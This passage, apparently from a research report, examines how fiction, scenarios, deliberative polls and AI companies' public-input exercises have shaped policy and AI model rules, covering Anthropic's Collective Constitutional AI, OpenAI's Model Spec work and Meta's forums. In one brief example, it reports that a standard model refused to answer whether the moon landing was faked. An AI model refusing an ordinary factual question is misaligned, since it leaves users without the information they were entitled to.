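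Chiva was in a position to know, but he had also started the Red Team, according to Université PSL, which ran it for the ministry. Outsiders can't check whether officials were already planning something similar. Chiva attributes the faster timetable to a real video. His former agency, the Agence de l'innovation de défense, claims less than he does. Its *Bilan d'activités 2024* describes the eight published scenarios as a basis for discussion among defence planners and names no decision that resulted from them.

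The best outside assessment is *Imaginer au-delà de l'imaginaire*, by Fayet and Férey (2023) for the French think tank Ifri. They found that forecasters within the ministry widely credited the Red Team, which cost over €2 million, with opening senior officers' minds to neglected subjects such as the environment. This counts as consideration, and the forecasters had no obvious need to flatter the project. But they also call the Red Team a marketing tool, and found that its stories had not yet spread through the whole ministry. Some officials thought 2040 to 2060 was too remote and couldn't see how the world would get there, a problem that backcasting might have eased.

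### "WarGames" and the president

There is better evidence that the film "WarGames" influenced a government than there is for any of these commissioned objects. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of the North American air defence command and nearly starts a nuclear war. It opened on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it the next night. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs what followed from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library.

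A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Studies and memos followed, and 15 months after asking the question, Reagan signed the first national directive on computer security.

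This nearly meets Pfeffer's test, since people witnessed the question and Kaplan traces it step by step to a specific decision. It is unclear whether the directive would have come without the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned about insecure networks in 1967, and a small group of officials had worried about them for more than a decade. Donald Latham, the directive's main author, knew that American spies were already breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and that others could do the same to the United States. The substance of the policy therefore came from the experts, while the film got the president interested and probably got them a directive years sooner.

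Congress then overrode the directive, which had put the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, in charge of securing private as well as government computers. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, got the law passed. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* also connects the film to the later Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and reports that legislators watched clips of it at hearings. The screenings show that legislators considered the film, but by then they also had real break-ins to consider.

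New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* counts the film as one of several such cases from those years. These cases can't show how often fiction affects policy, because nobody has counted the films that presidents watched without any effect on policy, but they do suggest what conditions fiction needs. "WarGames" was a box-office hit, and President Reagan, a former film star, saw it in its first weekend, whereas Soulaje reached an MP's researcher.

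The film is also a poor example of wider participation. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes visited Ware, who had helped design software for the real air defence computer. He told them their plot was plausible because some officers left a connection open to work from home. An insider's neglected warning reached the president through the film. *AI 2027* followed a similar route, from a former OpenAI employee to the vice president. In both cases fiction helped specialists to be heard, while the public took part only as an audience.

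### Whose worries?

A common criticism of design fiction is that professional designers present their own worries as the public's. ProtoPolicy is open to this criticism even though older people took part from the start. *Co-designing design fictions*, a journal article on the project, describes 21 citizens aged 65 to 94 as co-creators of both designs. The citizens supplied ideas and responses to government policy, but the studio wrote the concepts and the managers chose between them. An MP who looked at Soulaje could not tell whether the preoccupation with euthanasia came from pensioners in Lancashire or from the designers.

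The designers reworked Soulaje with more attention to safeguards, then took the designs back to Halton, where twelve people discussed them in September. They revised Soulaje again after that discussion. It was a real check on the designers, but it came two months after the presentation in Parliament. Holding it first would have taken little extra effort, and the politicians would have known which parts the participants recognised as theirs.

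A commissioner's worries can also find their way into the scenarios. In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, Sangar (2025) examines one of the French stories, in which people retreat into sealed online worlds, civilian authorities are helpless, and the army steps in to reunite the country. Sangar argues that such stories teach the public to see the army as the only institution that can cope. The writers officially had a free hand, yet they made their client the hero. Sangar's reading of the plot is convincing, and the paper shows that the story reached a wide audience, since the first book of scenarios was a bestseller. It would take an experiment to find out whether readers came away trusting civilian government less.

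Participatory designers reply that the public should make the things itself. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026), in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, tried this with AI agents in three workshops in 2024 and 2025. The first two brought in eight and six members of the public, including students, priests, journalists and retirees. Participants continued a story from an opening written by the organisers, a method called story completion. In the opening, the narrator wakes up to find that something extraordinary, or something awful, "had happened with the AI agent". Participants then built models of agents from Lego, modelling clay and magazine cuttings, and described the good and bad effects the agents might have on a community.

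Story completion suits people who don't consider themselves writers, because they don't have to start from a blank page. Offering both "extraordinary" and "awful" also avoids assuming that the machine fails. But both openings put an AI agent in the narrator's life from the first line, so someone who wants no such agent has to begin by removing it.

The two groups produced 14 models. In the third workshop, 43 officials, AI specialists, people from industry and campaigners worked in groups, each with two or three of the models and a workbook based on the earlier sessions. They placed each agent on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, judged whether it would work, and listed what government and industry would have to provide. This gave the citizens' ideas an expert audience, which most workshop objects never get. However, the experts' main task was to work out how to build the agents. A retiree who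 had made a model as a warning would have learned little from an estimate of when the agent could be built. None of the citizens was there to object, because each workshop had new participants.

Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They regret that the people who made the models missed the discussion of them, and they say that how to turn such ideas into working systems is still unsolved. They also opened the first two workshops with a short introduction to AI, and they answer "No. Of course not." to their own question of whether computer scientists can give one without nudging people.

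So participatory practice only partly answers the criticism. Participants decide what the object is, but organisers still choose the opening line, the introduction and what happens to the object afterwards. Organisers could give up more control by letting participants rewrite the opening, sending the makers along with their models, and publishing the refusals next to the ideas.

Using an AI model for some of the writing could undo part of the gain. Osipova and colleagues propose a writing assistant that uses language models to suggest story openings and continue what participants write. They hope its odd suggestions will prompt people to think beyond familiar ideas, but they acknowledge that AI systems also embed widespread institutional visions of the future. The assistant could therefore suggest the industry's usual vision to a citizen writing about life with AI. They propose that participants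 look for such biases and write against them, which depends on people noticing when a suggestion they like contains an assumption they would reject.

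## Controlled experiments on deliberation, scenarios and stories

An experiment can test whether an assistant's suggestions, a story or a weekend of discussion changes what people think. Researchers divide people into two groups at random, give one group the treatment and the other something else, and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is unlikely to come from the kind of people who volunteered. Members of the Belgian AI panel grew more trusting of AI after the organisers changed the speakers, but the panel had no randomly assigned comparison group.

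Experiments can rarely show an effect on a government's decision, because researchers cannot randomly assign citizens' assemblies to governments. Experiments on advanced AI are also difficult because participants have to react to a simulated technology and may behave differently when the real one arrives. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) suspect that this problem has put many researchers off.

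### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, "America in One Room", was a deliberative poll like Nova Scotia's, but it had a comparison group of 844 voters who answered the same questions without the briefing or the discussion. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants read arguments for and against 47 proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Each person rated the proposals privately from 0 to 10 before and after the event, and the group never voted.

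Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and by Sunday their average positions had moved closer on 20 of them. They moved no closer on a Green New Deal. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to take fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, but on economic questions participants moved to the right. The comparison group hardly changed, which rules out that month's news as the explanation. But people willing to spend a weekend with their political opponents may be more open than most to changing their minds, in which case the same weekend would change other people's views less.

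Fishkin and colleagues credit the discussion more than the reading. They cite earlier deliberative polls that tested the two separately, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. They think participants who have to explain their views to others focus more on being right and less on defending their party. The Dallas experiment couldn't test this because every participant received both the information and the discussion. If they are right, a government couldn't get the same results more cheaply by mailing everyone the briefing booklet.

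Most of the change faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) asked both groups the same questions ten months later. On immigration, participants had moved 1.17 points to the left over the weekend, and 0.34 points of that shift remained. Across all the issues, the lasting shift disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in the comparison group. Participants still voted differently from the comparison group a year later, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement.

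They argue that the fading doesn't matter for consultation, because a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable for a decision that ministers will make within months, but less reassuring for limits on AI, which would need public support for years. If even the people who went to Dallas mostly drifted back to their earlier views, a government can't expect an assembly's conclusions to hold among voters who never heard the arguments.

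### An AI mediator

Deliberative weekends in hotels are expensive and involve few people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether AI could take over part of the process. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

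Each member of a small group, usually of five people, writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election. Members then criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system revises it.

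The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 of the groups, one person acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the others preferred. These mediators had some training but were not professionals. Members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time, a modest advantage.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within each group by subtracting the percentage of members on one side from the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups split three to two. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge, much like the people in earlier deliberative polls who only received information. Human mediators seemed to produce similar convergence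 in the rounds they won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

The team repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to mirror the British population, who met online for three one-hour sessions. Agreement rose again, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert testimony and the system doesn't check facts. Members who start out misinformed could therefore agree on a statement that is well written but false.

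The mediator took account of dissenters even though it aimed for approval. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had the same weight in the first drafts, rising to 36% after the written criticism. Ordinary AI summaries seem to do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 300 opinions on each topic, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. Taiwan's deliberation used a language model to combine the ideas of 45 groups, so this weakness could affect real policy advice. Letting participants object to the draft would be an easy safeguard.

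Later experiments have tried AI as a facilitator of live discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator reached the correct decision. Two versions of an AI facilitator each raised this to 26 of 46. That is a large improvement, but the question of how fast AI should advance has no correct answer, unlike this task. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) compared AI facilitators with human facilitators, a simple message and no intervention. In every condition, 77% to 80% of members wanted to work with the same group again. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) gave groups five minutes to divide money among charities and acknowledges that this probably limited how much a facilitator could help. None of these tasks resembles several days of argument about a policy.

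Critics also question whether a system should maximise consensus. Volpe, as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), argues that doing so may work against people's freedom to reason for themselves, and that Habermas never made consensus the aim of discussion. A group statement can record a settled disagreement, as Tessler and colleagues reply, but a system that selects statements by predicted approval will presumably choose mild wording over a sharp demand, much as Snohomish County's 80% threshold favoured proposals that few people minded.

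### People who were not in the room

A government that uses a citizens' assembly to make a policy more acceptable has to win over the millions of people who didn't attend. Survey experiments can test whether an assembly does this by varying what people are told about its role in the same decision. In an invented example, 3,000 people read that their government will require AI developers to hold a licence. A third read nothing more, a third also read that a citizens' assembly proposed the licence, and a third also read that the government overrode an assembly's advice against it. Everyone then rates how fair the decision was. Comparing the first two groups shows whether an assembly's backing helps. If the third group gives the lowest rating, overriding an assembly makes the decision seem less fair than holding no assembly at all.

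Reviews disagree about how strong the evidence is that deliberation affects people who do not take part. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018. They concluded that most claims about effects on non-participants, and about long-term effects on participants, were tentative because there was so little research. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, a summary of 66 studies, reports "consistent evidence" that merely learning about an assembly makes people trust their government and one another more. Newer research may explain some of the difference. But People Powered wrote its summary partly to help people campaign for assemblies, and it required only three supporting studies for each finding, which is a low threshold for calling evidence consistent.

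The risk of ignoring advice deserves a proper test because the French case can't settle it. The public came to see France's climate convention as a failure despite its influence, but we can't tell from this whether people would have trusted President Macron more if he had never called it. The three-way comparison above could at least measure how people judge such a choice on paper, although briefly reading about a broken promise is milder than watching one unfold over a year.

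### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

Scenario work should make people less certain by showing them several futures, but it could instead make one future seem more likely than it is.

Consider the claim that some government will pause the training of advanced AI before 2032. Now consider a story in which an AI agent blacks out a large city, voters blame the developers, and parliament passes a pause. Suppose the blackout has a 20% chance, voters have a 50% chance of blaming the developers if it happens, and parliament has a 40% chance of acting if they do. The whole story then has a probability of

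0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4%.

The general claim includes this story and every other route to a pause, such as a treaty or a court order. If the other routes add eight percentage points, the claim has a 12% chance, three times that of the story. Many readers would still find the story more likely, because each event explains the next, while the claim gives no reason for a pause. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, so adding an uncertain detail makes a story less probable even when it makes the story more convincing.

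*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story, so it is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, even if its general claim about rapid progress is right. A workshop can show participants when they overrate scenarios by asking how likely each of several is, a check that someone who reads a single scenario doesn't have. If they give four scenarios, no two of which can both happen, chances of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, the total is 130%, so they have overrated at least one.

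However, vivid detail may sometimes make a future seem less likely. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, showed American parents two versions of 2050, one with limited action on climate change and one with strong action. Some parents read a formal report, while others read AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child, whose name, age and location they had supplied. The letters increased parents' empathy with future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to charity. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, perhaps because a specific happy ending gives people more to doubt. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

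The experiment is flawed because Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios. Of these, 659 read the report, but only 515 and 480 read the two letters. More parents apparently dropped out of the letter groups, so the groups may no longer have been alike.

Studies of beliefs about AI are weaker still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled 89 people at a public lecture at Harvard. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the study had no comparison group, and people who already put the risk at about 50% are hardly typical. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked 42 people to estimate how likely the US and China were to cooperate, after asking about half of them to imagine being a US president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. With roughly 21 people in each group, chance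 alone could produce a sizeable difference.

Only one of these experiments tested a well-known insider's scenario on people who know the technology. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned AI researchers and engineers one of four readings. These included an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but no reading had a clear effect. One participant dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final questions, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed small or moderate effects. Experts also have more settled views on AI than most people do, so a story might influence citizens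 more.

### Robots, headlines and a cyberattack

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears from films. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, writing in Good Authority, describe an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They reminded half the sample of science fiction by asking which films and series they had seen, then asked about the weapons. The other half answered the same questions in the reverse order. Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" changed opinion overall. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

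The experiment randomly assigned the reminder, but not how much participants had already watched *Terminator* films. Heavy viewers may have already disliked such weapons, so only the effect of the reminder is experimental evidence. That effect suggests that mentioning a story has little influence on people unless they already know it.

Arguments from necessity seem to persuade more people. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) reports that public support for autonomous weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. The companies' old argument that nobody could slow AI down, because rivals would carry on, also appeals to necessity.

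*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. Across three experiments, it found no evidence that such fiction lowers political trust. Sangar feared that the French army's stories would teach readers to distrust civilian government. The experiments did not use those stories, but the results give organisers a reason to measure more than trust when they present a panel with a frightening scenario.

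Some people similarly worry that talk of AI causing extinction, much of it from developers, distracts the public from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The catastrophe items raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence about the public's attention, but not about that of legislators, who have to choose which bill to debate first.

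Campaign groups have drawn a practical lesson from the same ranking. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues from message tests with 1,063 people that harms to jobs, relationships and mental health rouse the public more than extinction does. But even with these more immediate harms, giving a date is not enough to rouse people. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which some respondents read that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, and others read 2030 or 2060. The researchers concluded that beliefs about automation were "stubborn".

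People may respond more when they help to write the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system much like the writing assistant that Osipova and colleagues proposed. It asks about a person's life, invents an event that disrupts it, and suggests the next words as the person writes. The event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 people), and a cyberattack on satellites in another (894 people). Comparison groups read an expert-written story about the same issue, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

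Writing made both risks feel closer than reading did. Compared with reading, it also raised support more for satellite security (by 0.54 standard deviations) than for science funding (by 0.16). If answers follow a bell curve, the typical writer was more supportive than about 71% of readers on satellites and 56% on science funding, where 50% would mean no difference. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on science funding was too small to distinguish from chance.

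The events differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing rather than reading. The science-funding readers, for example, got a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. But the pattern fits the letters from 2050. Writing had almost no effect on policy views among people who already knew something about science funding, and most parents have probably heard a lot about climate change. Most people know little about how advanced AI is developed, so a personal story could change their views more.

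### Why briefings need competing stories

Experiments measure how far a story moves the typical participant, and these average effects look small beside the one "WarGames" had on President Reagan. A story that leaves almost everyone unmoved can still change policy if it moves the person in charge, while a large shift among citizens, like the one in Dallas, may change no policy.

Stories can also change how people regard those who disagree with them, an effect that field reports rarely measure. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people who read accounts based on lived experience reported more respect and trust for those who disagreed with them than people who read accounts based on opinions, but their own positions did not change. A panel divided over AI could use such accounts to keep the discussion civil without pushing it towards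 an answer. Organisers would have to disclose any AI authorship, since some readers were upset to learn of it only afterwards.

None of these techniques favours citizens over developers. In the As-If Machine, the AI mostly supplied the concrete details, and participants put their own emotions into a plot that somebody else had set up. A campaigner could have them write about losing a job to an AI agent, and an AI company could have them write about a daughter who dies in 2034, a year before the discovery of a cure that faster research would have found in time. Both stories would feel personal without showing how likely their events are.

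Whoever chooses a panel's briefing material can therefore sway the panel with one well-told story about the future, even if every fact in it is correct. A panel on the pace of AI should read several accounts of similar length and vividness, including one in which speed saves lives, one in which it causes deaths, and one in which progress is slower than either side expects. Each account should be written by people who believe it, and critics should be able to respond. Organisers could also vary the order in which small groups read the accounts and compare what the groups recommend. If the groups that first read the account in which speed saves lives want faster development than the other groups do, the organisers will know that the reading order shaped the advice.

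## Records of public input exercises run by AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have run their own public input exercises, which can give the public a direct way to influence a company's decisions. The company chooses the question and the participants, and decides what to do with the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they want their models to follow, so outsiders can check whether a rule changed after an exercise. But nearly all the evidence on why it changed comes from the companies and their partners.

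### From public statements to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, invited about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic already trained its model, Claude, on a "constitution", a list of principles its staff had compiled. In a policy memo on the project, Anthropic acknowledged that a few developers mostly set the values of AI models and that the public had little chance to influence those values.

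*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of the exercise. The 1,002 participants roughly matched US adults by age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who said they had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilot participants had been confused and gone off topic. Huang and colleagues thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest in AI than discussing it with friends or family, so the sample probably left out many people who would encounter AI only when an employer or a benefits office started using it.

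Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they did not discuss the statements with one another.

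The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. It dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model could not report anything.

To choose among the rest, the researchers looked for statements that people with different outlooks could accept. Polis sorted participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. The score of a statement s was the share of group A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of group B:

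score(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

In a hypothetical example, group A has 70% of the participants and group B has 30%. If 95% of A and 60% of B like a statement, about 85% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.57. A statement that 86% of each group likes has almost the same overall support but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included. The researchers set this cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

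*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, welcomes the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a large dissenting group can block a statement, but it does not protect a minority too small or scattered to form a group. If 40 wheelchair users had all rejected a statement that everyone else liked, it would still have passed easily.

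Next, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. One statement asked the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and another asked it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both were left out because each appealed to one group but not enough to the other, so the public constitution took no position on which should come first.

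In the last step, Anthropic used its Constitutional AI method to train two small models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own. It kept everything else the same, including the random seed. In this method, a grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training on many of these choices teaches the final model to prefer answers of that kind.

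The two models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a bias test, and disability was among the categories that improved most. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. According to the paper's text, the standard model led on harmlessness by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. However, the paper's table labels the score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

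The difference is clearer in individual answers. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model's answer fits the public's preference for objectivity, but the researchers chose such questions because they expected the models to differ.

None of these tests measures whether the public model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* also says that using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. For instance, if no prompt involves a disabled user, a principle about disability gives the grader little basis for choosing between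 responses.

The public model was an experiment and not a product, but Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) records that the company used a principle from the exercise in Claude 3, released in March 2024. The principle tells Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic credits it with reducing stereotypes in the model's answers.

This case comes close to passing Pfeffer's test for influence. Anthropic's earlier published constitution opposed discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility, and the company names the exercise as the source of the principle it added on disability access. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the exercise mattered, but a company inventing an effect would probably have claimed more than one principle. Staff might have thought of disability access anyway, though nothing suggests they were about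 to. The effect on the product is therefore fairly well established, but it is very small, since Anthropic credits the exercise with one principle and about half of the public's 95 ideas were new to the company.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document explaining how it wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic reported that it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, and it hopes to hear in future from specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. In the announcement, Anthropic did not mention a new public vote or explain what happened to the principle on disability. A constitution made of explanations may be better for training, but it is harder to put to a public vote, because people cannot agree or disagree with a long explanation in one click.

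Anthropic has since used an AI interviewer to hear from far more people. In December 2025 it asked Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI, and nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. They included a technical support specialist in the United States who had been laid off because an employer wanted to use AI instead. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* uses the same interviews to show AI's benefits, quoting a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. The company's Societal Impacts team says it turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, but it does not link any particular change to these interviews. All the participants were existing users, so the exercise did not include people who avoid AI.

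### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began by paying other people to design public input processes. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) mostly reports lessons about method. One team worked with Americans on how an AI assistant should handle difficult topics, including vaccines, and produced guidelines that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The same team repeatedly encountered a small group who thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers at all, and majority voting overruled them. Several teams found that opinions changed often,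 sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of the models' behavior than others were.

No rule changed as a direct result of the grants, but OpenAI responded by setting up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems. This is the closest any of these exercises came to structural change, though a company can close a team at any time.

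In May 2024 OpenAI published the first Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and invited comments for about two weeks. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a news item from the time, noted that the company had not explained whether or how it would use the comments. OpenAI released a new version in February 2025 and said that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some of the changes.

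The most complete record is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, looked at requests on which reasonable people might want different answers. For each request, they ranked four possible replies and explained their ranking. They did not read OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

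The 80% figure is less independent than it seems. OpenAI wrote the requests and replies, and it acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the reasoning model interpreted the Spec. The model could have agreed with participants because of that training, even where the Spec's wording supported a different answer.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning rankings into rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and checked whether the wording brought the Spec closer to the participants' views. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept. Nobody asked the participants whether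 the proposals reflected what they had meant.

Two third-party summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not.

| What many participants wanted | Decision | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political content written for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or campaign | Adopted | A clarification of a rule that already allowed general political persuasion |
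| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused for now | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a huge scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needs more research and better safeguards |

OpenAI adopted the change that clarified an existing permission, but not the two larger changes that would have altered what the models do. Even a later decision to allow erotica would be weak evidence of public influence, because OpenAI had already said it intended to move in that direction.

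OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the political request. The danger is that a campaign could send ten million different messages, each written for its reader, but the exercise showed participants only one message to one voter, which may seem harmless. The case also complicates the idea that public input would make AI companies more cautious. Citizens' juries on GM food consistently asked for more caution than the industry wanted, but these participants often wanted the model to do more. Selection may partly explain this, since they had agreed to spend their time reviewing AI replies, and the grant teams had already found that online recruits tend to like AI.

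The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), produced a dataset instead of a new rule. It contains about 15,000 criteria that the same participants wrote or rated for 986 requests. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, while another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. New raters preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

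Hitzig and colleagues describe the dataset mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and they warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the group. Some of its criteria still conflict. In the list for a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", one criterion requires the model not to express personal opinions, and another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are morally equal to heterosexual ones. A company could defend either position, but the list makes it easy for critics to see and dispute the value judgement the company would be making.

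OpenAI lists collective alignment as one way it is investing in public feedback on the Model Spec. The record so far consists of some changes after the pilots, a clearer rule on political content, and a lot of published data.

### Meta and the forum on AI agents

Meta chose a more deliberative method. Since 2022 it has run "community forums" with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first was about bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, and one in 2023 was about how AI chatbots should behave. Like the weekend the lab ran in Dallas, the forums were deliberative polls with a control group, but people in several countries took part online.

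The Stanford lab later organised a joint forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. If one company consults its users and then makes its agent get permission before spending their money, it may lose customers to a rival whose agent pays without asking. Companies that hear the same answer at the same time in a shared forum have less reason to fear this, although they are not obliged to act on it.

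Control groups make the forums better evidence about public opinion than the exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic. But control groups can't show what a company would have done without the forum, and there is no clear public record of a product decision that resulted from either Meta's forums or the joint one.

Researchers have also released a large collection of preferences through Meta's account on a data-sharing site. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* describes 233,319 comparisons between AI answers, made by people in five countries. The participants did not deliberate as they would in a forum, but the paper has a useful lesson for anyone running one. Researchers learn more about how people's preferences differ by deliberately varying the candidate answers. A participant given four versions of the same reply would have little to choose between, however freely she could rank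 them.

### What the companies did not ask

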